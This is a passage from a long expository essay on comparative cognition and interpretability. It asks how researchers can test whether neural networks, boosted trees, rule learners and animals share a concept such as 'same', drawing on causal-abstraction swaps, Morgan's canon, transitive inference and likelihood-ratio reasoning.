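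A small hand-built network in the same paper shows what an internal value can look like. If the letters enter as numbers, with A as 1, B as 2 and so on, one hidden unit holds the first number minus the second and another holds the second minus the first, with negative results set to 0. Both units are 0 for AA, but for DE they are 0 and 1. Together, their values encode whether the first pair is the same, and the swap copies them from DEFF into AABC.

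Trained networks are rarely this tidy. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) used a three-layer network in which each object was a list of random numbers. The network could handle objects it had never seen, but no group of neurons held the result for one pair. The researchers therefore looked for a rotation of the activations, like turning the axes of a graph, that would put that result in some of the coordinates. They applied the rotation, swapped those coordinates, rotated the activations back and let the network finish. With the right rotation, the network responded to the swaps as the three-step algorithm would.

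The search could fail, which makes its success more informative. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment and included a rival algorithm that stores the first object's identity instead of a comparison. Swaps based on that algorithm stayed at about 50%.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that agreement between two models under interventions does not by itself show where each value is located. Anyone who claims that a network has a separate value for "first pair same" must therefore also identify a separate set of coordinates for it.

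### The same swap in trees and rules

For a rule learner, the internal value can be a variable. Suppose it has learned this clause, where R is either "same" or "different":

match(W,X,Y,Z) :- relation(W,X,R), relation(Y,Z,R)

With AABC, the program sets R to "same" for the first pair and then fails on the second because B and C are different. If the researcher changes R to "different" after the first step, the second step succeeds and the answer becomes "match".

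An equivalent program might use two clauses:

match(W,X,Y,Z) :- same(W,X), same(Y,Z)

match(W,X,Y,Z) :- different(W,X), different(Y,Z)

Here the value for the first pair appears in both clauses, so changing it means making same(W,X) false and different(W,X) true. A researcher who changed only the first clause would still get "no match" and might wrongly conclude that the program does not use the relation.

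In boosted trees, the obvious things to swap are the results of the splits. The researcher could send AABC down the branches that DEFF took wherever a split tests one of the first two letters, and otherwise let AABC follow its own path. But every tree would then give the same output it gives for DEBC, so the swap would only test whether the trees answer DEBC correctly, which they could do by memorizing it.

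Adding a column for the difference within each pair makes the value easier to find. But the experimenter, rather than the trees, has then made the comparison, and changing all the splits on that column is the same as changing the column itself.

The ensemble only adds up its trees' outputs, so it has no later stage that could use a stored result. It also cannot solve the task by using some trees for the first pair and others for the second. The total would then be one number for the first pair plus another for the second, and by the same argument as for trees of depth one, such a sum cannot give "match" for both same-same and different-different and "no match" for the other two combinations. Some trees therefore have to test both pairs. An experimenter could create an intermediate value by training one ensemble to classify single pairs and passing its two outputs to a second ensemble.

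| System | Candidate for "first pair same" | What a successful swap shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rule with a relation variable | The value of R | The program uses the relation as the clause indicates |
| Boosted trees with letter columns | Results of all splits on the first two letters | The trees answer the combined input correctly |
| Boosted trees with difference columns | Results of all splits on the first difference | The trees use a comparison that somebody supplied |
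| Two ensembles in sequence | The first ensemble's answer for the first pair | The second ensemble uses that answer |
| Neural network | Coordinates found by a search | The network may have a separate value, if control tests rule out a fault in the search |

### Do networks become more alike?

A shared concept would be less surprising if networks that learn separately tended to organize information in the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they do. As vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which items they represent as close together and which as far apart, even though one kind processes pictures and the other text. The hypothesis is that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which the researchers compare to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

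*Representing Beauty* (2025) describes stronger evidence from Jha and colleagues, who translated between the internal spaces of different models without any examples of matching points. That should be possible only if the spaces have much the same shape.

Gröger and colleagues tested the hypothesis again with their corrected scores, using 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that better models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, but not about the distances between them or the overall layout. A correlation of 0.45 is still moderate, so the result weakens the case for wider agreement but does not eliminate it.

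In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA covers the whole layout and depends on numerical similarities. They devised a measure that covers the whole layout but ignores distances. In each model, they joined all the items with the shortest possible set of links, then counted how many links the two models shared. More capable models agreed more on these links too. When the researchers also required the distances to agree, the trend weakened at both scales. The models seem to converge on which items are related, and much less on how far apart they are.

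It is unclear what this convergence means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging towards, and that the result also depends on the data used in the comparison. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity between internal structures is not enough to establish what they represent, and suggests studying how models use them in tasks.

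Capable models can also solve one task in different ways. Sun and Toneva compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They used the measure that had separated their sorting algorithms from the counting ones, on which a score of 1 means that two models cannot be told apart by their activations. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Earlier studies that traced the models' working parts by hand also found that the families differ.

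All this evidence comes from neural networks, and most of it concerns ordinary pictures and text. It gives little reason to expect a transformer and a set of boosted trees to converge on a relation between two letters.

### Mappings that fit too easily

Causal abstraction depends on the mapping between the system and the algorithm, and a flexible mapping can make a system appear to implement an algorithm that it doesn't. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates this with a circuit that takes two pairs of letters. The circuit holds a value D₁, which is 1 if the letters in the first pair are the same and 0 if not. It computes its output, D₂, directly from all four letters, without using D₁. D₂ is 1 for "match" and 0 for "no match".

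Copying D₁ from DEFF into AABC changes nothing, so a plain swap correctly shows that the circuit does not use D₁. But suppose the mapping defines "second pair same" as D₁ and D₂ being equal, which gives the right result for every input. For AABC, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so the second pair counts as different. If the researcher sets "first pair same" to 0 and keeps the second pair as different, D₁ becomes 0 and D₂ must become 1 to differ from it. The circuit then answers "match", as the three-step algorithm predicts, but only because the researcher has overwritten D₂, which is the final answer, to satisfy the mapping.

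Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be any one-to-one function, it can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task, under a few assumptions. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input, every output is reachable from every layer, and the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

In these experiments, flexible mappings worked even on networks that could not do the task, evidently because the mappings had learned to do it themselves. Swaps gave the predicted answer more than 80% of the time on Premack's task in networks with random weights, and 100% of the time on sentences like the one about John and Mary in untrained language models.

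One response is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. In the language experiments, the success of simple mappings followed the model's own progress in training more closely. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that simple mappings can mislead too. They imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that registers whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A mapping can still combine this neuron with the direction in the activations that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping in a value from a sentence about a woman then turns "is" into "are", which wrongly suggests that the model chooses its verbs by gender.

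They call such a false link a parasite feature, and D₁ in the circuit can act as one. They also found parasite features in real models, on tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings slightly more flexible than rotations. Passing the swap test is therefore necessary but not sufficient to establish a claim about a model's algorithm.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* offers a different reply to the theorem. It accepts that a network may implement many algorithms in a minimal sense, but argues that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do with new inputs. A mapping that Sutter and colleagues fitted with one set of names failed this test when they tried it with another set. A researcher could run the same test on the letter task by fitting the mapping with 20 letters and testing it with the other six.

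New inputs would not expose every parasite feature, though. The idle gender neuron would also register gender for new nouns, so the false link could carry over to them. Removing the neuron would expose the false link, because the model's ordinary answers would not change. Researchers should therefore erase the information they think a network uses and check that its performance suffers. They should also run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network, and try a rival algorithm that ought to fail. If all these tests turn out as they should, the case for the proposed algorithm is fairly strong, although a mapping nobody has considered may still fit equally well.

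### The same output from different organization

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that produce exactly the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and outputs its colour, so the picture shows everything the network does. The researchers could also draw each hidden neuron's activity as a picture.

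One network came from Picbreeder, an experiment that evolved networks through a search with no fixed target. The other learned to reproduce the finished skull image by ordinary training. The evolved network was close to what Kumar and colleagues call a unified, factored representation, in which one part handles each regularity and separate features stay separate. The trained network was fractured, handling a single regularity in several disconnected places, and entangled, so that parts that should have been independent affected one another.

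When the researchers varied individual weights, the evolved network produced much more coherent variations on the picture than the network trained in the ordinary way. Kumar and colleagues suspect that fractured organization also makes large models worse at generalizing and at learning new things, but their evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. They do not claim that all networks trained in the ordinary way have fractured organization.

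Boosted trees with one input column for each letter in each place are a simple case of fracture. They may classify all 676 pairs of capital letters correctly, but they use separate tests for A A, B B and so on. The single rule same(A,A), where A stands for any letter, covers every matching pair.

### What an internal difference refutes

Whether such a difference matters depends on which of the four claims about a shared concept the researcher is making. The trees and the rule use different algorithms at any level of description that distinguishes 26 separate tests from one general comparison, but they agree across all capital letters. The two skull networks also give the same colour at every point in the picture, regardless of how their neurons differ.

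The claim of shared use is harder to judge because it concerns what the learners would do in other tasks. An internal difference is a reason to doubt the claim and to look for a difference in behaviour, for example with the reversal test. If the learners behave alike in that test and in every other task that needs the relation, calling their concepts different because of their wiring adds no prediction about what they will do.

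Some people will still care how a learner reaches its result. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Someone who looks only at the price will rate them equally, but an employer has good reason not to. The two methods also differ in how they affect the other side and in what is likely to happen at the next negotiation, so the employer is judging more outcomes than the price. An engineer replacing a transformer with trees should likewise decide which outcomes matter before treating a difference inside the models as a difference in what they understand.

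## Choosing between a simpler and a richer explanation

Two explanations may still fit all the evidence after tests of transfer, errors and internal workings. The learner may be using the relation "same", or it may have stored answers or be following some cruder rule. Comparative psychologists' traditional rule for such cases is to prefer the explanation that credits the animal with less.

### Morgan's canon

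In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote that we may "in no case" explain an action by "a higher psychical faculty" if we can explain it by one "which stands lower in the psychological scale". Psychologists call this rule Morgan's canon. Morgan's own dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. It had first lifted the latch by accident, and escaping taught it to do so again, though the behaviour looked like an understanding of latches.

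Morgan added that the canon still allows us to explain a particular action by a higher process if there is independent evidence that the animal has that process.

Morgan based his canon on evolution and denied that it was about simplicity. If higher faculties evolved from lower ones, an animal may have the lower ones and not yet the higher, so anyone who credits it with the higher ones has to give a reason. It is often simpler to say that an animal reasoned than to describe how it slowly learned a habit, but Morgan wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Ages of erosion formed the Colorado canyon, for example, though a sudden crack in the earth would be a simpler explanation.

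Philosophers have generally thought Morgan's argument for his canon fatally flawed. In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) think it is better than that, given Morgan's assumptions that an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If so, behaviour that the lower faculty already produces is no evidence of the advantage a higher one would have needed to evolve. They aim to explain Morgan's reasoning, not to defend the canon.

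Over 70% of the researchers surveyed in *The hidden side of animal cognition research* agreed that Morgan's canon is important for interpreting experiments, though many of those who commented called it ambiguous. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the dominant interpretation today as a preference for simplicity, but Morgan rejected simplicity as a ground for the canon.

### Objections to a standing preference

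In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick distinguishes four rules that go by that name. The strictest, adopted by some behaviourists, bans all explanations in terms of mental states. Under the second, researchers accept the lower explanation whenever it fits the data. Under the third, they withhold belief in the higher explanation until they have eliminated the lower ones. The fourth and mildest is only a reminder of past mistakes, such as those about Clever Hans.

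Accepting the lower explanation by default means believing something that the data support no better than its rival, when one could stay undecided. It is more reasonable to only withhold belief from higher explanations, but this guards against just one kind of mistake, which is accepting a higher explanation on insufficient evidence. Psychologists made the opposite mistake when they assumed for decades, also on insufficient evidence, that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour. Fitzpatrick also points to Karl von Frisch, who needed decades to establish that honeybees tell one another where food is. Throughout that time, he could have accepted the lower explanation that bees merely follow the scent of returning foragers. If he had done so at the start, he might never have made the discovery.

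The philosopher Elliott Sober showed that simplicity does not justify Morgan's canon, because different measures of simplicity conflict. Suppose people and chimpanzees behave alike on a task. Crediting the chimpanzee with a lower process keeps its psychology simple, but then two mechanisms must have evolved separately. If both species inherited one higher process from a common ancestor, the evolutionary explanation is simpler but the chimpanzee's psychology is richer. Sober's remedy for hasty attributions is "empiricism". Fitzpatrick turns this into a symmetrical rule that researchers should endorse an explanation, higher or lower, only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives.

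Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss made a related point about default hypotheses, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A statistical test is built around the null hypothesis that a treatment has no effect, and the researcher can calculate how much variation to expect if that hypothesis is true. No such calculation makes "the animal is only forming associations" the default hypothesis. Andrews and Huss therefore ask sceptics to explain why the proper null hypothesis is theirs rather than the hypothesis that animals do have psychological properties.

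Adrian Currie's reading answers part of this challenge. He takes "lower" traits to be ancient ones that evolve easily, so we should expect to find them in many species. Morgan's canon then becomes a claim about how probable an explanation is before the experiment, and evidence about related species can support or weaken that claim. But Irina Mikhalevich points out that this reasoning can become circular. If researchers credit association whenever the data also allow a richer explanation, they will record association everywhere, and they cannot then use those records to justify the practice.

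### Association as a contender

Associative learning means learning links between events, or between an action and what follows it. In *Simple minds*, Heyes (2011) defends it as a candidate explanation for any intelligent behaviour in animals, but not as the default explanation.

Her main example is an experiment by Horner and colleagues with six female chimpanzees. Each chose a coloured token from a bucket. One colour earned a piece of banana for both the chooser and a partner next door, while the other earned banana only for the chooser. The chimpanzees chose the shared reward more often when a partner was present, and chose at random when the next enclosure was empty. The experimenters took this as evidence that chimpanzees are sensitive to the needs of others.

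But the banana came wrapped in paper that rustled loudly. A chimpanzee heard the rustle just before eating, so she may have come to like the sound, as Pavlov's dogs came to respond to a bell. The shared reward produced two rustles, while the selfish reward produced only one. With nobody next door, both colours produced one rustle, which would explain why the preference disappeared. Heyes concludes only that the experiment could not show whether this happened. Serving the banana unwrapped would be one way to find out.

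Association also has its own signs, so researchers don't have to infer it by elimination. One sign is blocking, in which an animal that has already learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that is later added to the light. Researchers have found blocking in honeybees, snails and flatworms, and in people making quick judgments about causes.

Associative learning can produce complicated behaviour. *What can associative learning do for planning?* notes the paradox that people credit associative learning with a Go program's superhuman play, yet dismiss it as too crude when it is a possible explanation for a chimpanzee's use of tools.

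### The inflated picture of human thought

The richer explanation usually relies on assumptions about how people think, and those assumptions may be wrong. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, uses "anthropofabulation" to mean measuring other minds against an exaggerated idea of human ones. A good deal of research in psychology contradicts the common-sense view that human thought is rational, open to introspection and independent of its surroundings. Anthropofabulation also affects how researchers run experiments. Some have tested children on a familiar caregiver's lap and chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with strangers, as if a caregiver's support could not affect how the children performed.

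Buckner applies the charge to the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do. He argues that an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets many examples, not one. Human vision takes in at least 10 to 12 distinct images a second, or at least 6,000 in ten minutes, and the brain may replay them during sleep. Buckner suggests tens of thousands of examples as a fairer count.

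That count is probably too generous, since successive glimpses of one toy are nearly identical and a learner gets less from them than from the same number of different toys. It also leaves some large gaps in experience, such as the one between AlphaGo, which played more than 100 million games against itself, and its opponent Lee Sedol, who could not have played more than 50,000. Still, the charge is a good reason to ask for evidence about people. Some people sort mixed displays of icons much as pigeons do, so a researcher who counts that pattern against a pigeon or a network should first check how many people show it.

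### What "lower" could mean for a machine

Morgan saw a difficulty in understanding minds very different from our own. He imagined a chronometer, a precise spring-driven clock, that tries to understand other timepieces. It would explain them all by springs and balance wheels, because it knows its own mechanism. If it could open them, it would recognize simpler chronometers as relatives, but it would be unsure about a kitchen clock driven by weights and a pendulum. Morgan thought people were in the same position with insects, and he confined his book to the higher vertebrates.

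Boosted trees, transformers and rule learners have no common ancestor, so there is no evolutionary scale on which to place what they do. One of the assumptions that Clatterbuck and Sober identify also fails, namely that a system with the higher solution must have the lower one too. A rule learner can find the higher solution, same(A,A), without ever having stored a list of matching pairs, which is the lower one.

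"Lower" might still mean something else. In the two-level task, for example, the learner judges whether two pairs of letters show the same relation. One explanation of a success is that the learner has stored a list of answers, and the other is that it classifies each pair and compares the results.

If the lower explanation is the one with the shorter description, it is clearly the procedure, which takes a few lines, whereas a complete list for 26 letters has 26⁴ = 456,976 entries. But length depends on the notation, since a match takes one clause in logic with variables and 26 separate tests in trees. A researcher who describes every learner in logical notation will make relations look simple even for learners that cannot express them.

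If we count assumptions about internal variables, the list becomes the simpler explanation, because the procedure needs an intermediate value for each pair and the list needs none. This measure is the closest to what many sceptics about animal minds mean by simplicity. It matters less for a trained model, because the researcher can look for the variables by swapping internal values instead of assuming them or doing without them.

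The remaining candidate, which adapts Currie's reading to machines, is the solution that the training method usually produces. With this candidate, the answer differs from one learner to the next.

| Meaning of "lower" | Boosted trees, one column per letter and place | Transformer | Rule learner with shared variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter description, in logical notation | Relation | Relation | Relation |
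| Fewer internal variables | List | List | List |
| Usual result of training | List | List or relation, depending on how varied the training symbols are | Relation |

Only the usual result of training bears directly on what is probably true of a particular model. Researchers can also measure this result, which nobody can do for evolution. If 80 of 100 earlier copies trained in the same way used the relation, the odds that the next copy will use it are 4 to 1 before any test. Mikhalevich's warning also applies here, because the researcher has to classify the earlier copies by positive evidence for each solution and not count every unclear case as using a list.

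### Weighing explanations by likelihood

A preference for one explanation can enter the calculation as a prior, meaning the odds before the test, and the results can then outweigh it. Suppose the relational account predicts that a learner will be right on 90% of new pairs, and the item-specific account predicts 50%. The learner gets 17 of 20 right. Each correct answer is 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times as probable on the relational account, and each error is only 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 times as probable. If the trials are independent, the results together favour the relational account by:

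1.8¹⁷ × 0.2³ ≈ 175 to 1

Someone who started with odds of 100 to 1 against the relation should now think it more likely than not, with odds of 1.75 to 1 in its favour. With 16 correct answers, the likelihood ratio is only about 19 to 1, and the same person should still favour the item-specific account by about 5 to 1.

Researchers who took the canon literally would have to ignore this result, because guessing produces 17 or more correct answers out of 20 about once in 776 tests. If they had to keep the lower explanation for as long as it was possible, no score would ever count against it.

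The figure of 175 also depends on the rival account. A rival based on resemblance between new and old pairs might predict 70% correct, in which case the same 17 correct answers favour the relational account by only about 2.7 to 1. If a rival also predicts 90%, every answer is equally probable on both accounts, so the ratio stays at 1 however many such trials the researcher runs. To distinguish those accounts, the researcher needs a case where their predictions differ, such as the pair A B for a learner that may be using distance in the alphabet.

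This calculation penalizes vague explanations. Suppose someone proposes that the learner has "some grasp" of the relation, and treats every accuracy from 50% to 100% as equally likely. Averaged over that range, the probability of exactly 17 correct answers is about 0.095, compared with 0.19 for the explanation that specifies 90% accuracy. The result favors the definite explanation by 2 to 1 because the vague one spreads its probability over more possible results. This fits Sober's view, which Fitzpatrick finds attractive, that when an appeal to simplicity in science seems legitimate, some other consideration usually justifies it.

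### Transitive inference

If Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cath, then Ann is taller than Cath. Psychologists call this transitive inference, and it was long considered a hallmark of rational thought. To test for it, an experimenter rewards an animal for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The animal then chooses between B and D, which it has never seen together. The experimenter leaves A and E out of this test because choosing A always earned food and choosing E never did. Pigeons, rats, monkeys and members of the crow family all tend to choose B.

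They may be reasoning from the pairs they learned. A simpler explanation is that their history of rewards has given each item a value, and they choose the item with the higher value. A small calculation shows why this can work even though B and D have matching records, each winning in one of its pairs and losing in the other.

Every value starts at 0. In each round the learner sees all four pairs, and the values change only after all four. For each pair, the rewarded item's value should be 1 higher than the other item's. The rewarded item's value rises and the other's falls, each by a quarter of the shortfall in that gap.

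| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| After round 2 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.44 |
| In the long run | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

In the first round, B loses as much to A as it gains from C. By the second round A is already somewhat ahead, so B loses only 0.19 to A and still gains 0.25 from C. The opposite happens to D, and the difference spreads inwards from the ends of the series. The learner ends up with a complete ranking without ever comparing B with D or applying a rule about "greater than".

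The pattern of errors across pairs separates the two explanations, but the choice of B alone does not. In the long-run ranking, B and D are 2 apart and B and C only 1, so a learner with slightly noisy values should do better on pairs that are further apart. A learner that reasons from premise to premise needs more steps for distant pairs, so it should be slower and less accurate on them.

*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for both patterns in the same learners. It calls the use of a learned ranking geometric and step-by-step reasoning algebraic. Forty people learned the order of seven items with feedback. They were more accurate on these items when the items were further apart in the order. On new items, with the relations shown on screen, they were less accurate and much slower when the items were further apart.

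Small transformers showed the same reversal after training to reason step by step. So did 15 of 18 language models that compared the populations of countries from memory and the heights of fictional people from statements in the prompt.

The researchers then erased the direction in the networks' activations that carried an item's rank. This damaged answers about familiar items but left step-by-step reasoning largely intact. Disabling the attention heads that read the statements had the opposite effect. This is strong evidence that one network can contain both mechanisms. It also means that the question of whether people deduce or compare values has no single answer, even for one person in one session.

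Russin and colleagues know of no nonhuman animal that has shown the reversed pattern. This is weak evidence that animals cannot reason in steps, because animals in the usual experiment become familiar with the items through training, and people tested on familiar items do not show the reversal either. Comparing a pigeon on trained items with a person on new ones would be an example of what Buckner describes. Russin and colleagues leave open whether the animals' ranking comes from simple association or something richer.

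Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, studied a simple model in which only the last layer learns. They prove that its answer for any untrained pair is one item's rank minus the other's, even though the model has no built-in ranking. On the ordinary task, it ranks the items correctly unless it represents every pair as a unit that shares nothing with other pairs. Apart from that exception, success with B and D is the expected result of training such a model and needs no further explanation.

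Another test adds an exception to the ranking. Nine items are in order, with item 1 highest, except that item 6 beats item 4. A model that ranks the items can memorize the exception, but under some settings this distorts the ranking so much that item 7 ends up above item 3. When Cheng and Lippl trained only the last layer of a language model on such relations, with a strong penalty on changing it, the model made this mistake more often than not. A learner that reasoned from the premises would not make it, because they lead from 3 down to 7 and never from 7 up to 3. Systematic errors on that pair therefore favour ranking over deduction as the explanation. Correct answers would fit either explanation, since a model that ranks the items gets the pair right under other settings.

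The rule learner is the clearest case of deduction. It can use two clauses:

above(A,B) :- beats(A,B)

above(A,B) :- beats(A,C), above(C,B)

The second clause repeats for as many steps as the distance requires. Boosted trees that make one split each are at the other extreme, because they can only add up one number for each item. That is enough to rank the items, a task long treated as a sign of logic, but not to tell whether two letters are the same.

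### What chimpanzees know about seeing

Sometimes no test can decide between the rival explanations. Experiments suggest that chimpanzees know what other chimpanzees can see, for example when they compete for food. Daniel Povinelli and other sceptics reply that the animals may only have learned rules about behaviour, such as "a rival will take food that lies in its direct line of gaze". But an animal that thinks about seeing must also notice lines of gaze, because it has no other way to tell what another animal sees.

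Tomasello and Call answered that one hypothesis about seeing accounts for many experiments, whereas the sceptics need a new rule for each. Fletcher and Carruthers added that the sceptics "predict" findings only after the fact. This complaint is fair by the likelihood calculation. If a sceptic would have written a different rule to fit the opposite result, the actual result gives the sceptic's account little support. The complaint does not apply to sceptics who state their rules beforehand.

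The philosopher Robert Lurz gave a general method for stating simpler explanations, which is to take any explanation in which one animal attributes a mental state to another and replace the mental state with the visible cues for it. Buckner's *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* describes an experiment that Lurz intended to defeat this method. A low-ranking chimpanzee learns that a dominant one takes real yellow bananas and ignores fake orange ones. Separately, using toys, it learns that a red transparent screen makes yellow things look orange. Then it sees a yellow banana on its own side of a red screen, with the dominant chimpanzee on the other side. If it understands that the banana looks orange to its rival, it should expect the rival to ignore the banana and should therefore take it.

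Buckner shows that a chimpanzee could make the same choice by following a rule about behaviour. It may have learned to treat a yellow thing behind a red screen as equivalent to an orange thing in plain view, and it already knows that rivals ignore orange bananas.

Lurz's method would also rule out concepts that people clearly have. People recognize cows by look, sound and smell, and a horse disguised well enough as a cow could fool anyone. By the same reasoning, nobody has a concept of a cow, only of cowlike appearances. Buckner concludes that the two sides disagree about what it takes to represent something, and that no experiment can settle the dispute until they agree on a criterion or reframe the question.

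A sceptic can always make the same replacement for a transformer that judges letters, saying that it detects "two nearly equal vectors" and not "the same letter". The researcher can test the two descriptions if they predict different results, as they would for unused tokens whose vectors have become nearly equal. If their predictions match for every case in the stated range and every change to the model, the descriptions differ only in wording.

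### Letting the cost of error set the standard

The evidence is rarely conclusive, so someone has to decide how much is enough. Jonathan Birch argues that when research on animal minds will guide policy, this decision should take into account the consequences of each possible mistake. For sentience, the capacity to feel, he proposed requiring only one credible sign in at least one species of an order, such as the one that includes crabs and lobsters. Michael Woodruff thought this standard was too weak and wanted many independent signs. Rachael Brown thought it was too demanding in cases where several weak signs point the same way but none is convincing alone.

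The underlying calculation is short. Crediting a learner with a concept is the better choice when:

odds that it has the concept > cost of wrongly crediting it ÷ cost of wrongly denying it

Suppose an engineer wants to replace a transformer with boosted trees. If the trees lack the concept, their failures will cost 50 times as much as keeping the transformer unnecessarily, so the engineer needs odds better than 50 to 1 that the trees have it. Seventeen correct answers out of 20 would raise even odds to 175 to 1, which is enough, but would raise odds of 100 to 1 against to only 1.75 to 1, which is far too low. For a researcher choosing which model to study next, either mistake may do equally little harm, in which case 1.75 to 1 is enough.

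How harmful each kind of mistake would be affects which decision is best, but it doesn't change which explanation is true. Researchers should therefore report the likelihood ratio, the rival explanations it compares and the prior separately, so that a reader who weighs the mistakes differently can reach a different decision from the same results.

For a given decision, the required odds should be the same for a pigeon, a person, a transformer and a set of decision trees. Researchers should consider the same rival explanations for each, and use different priors only where they have evidence about learners of that kind. If a mistake would have serious consequences, they should raise the required odds for all of them.
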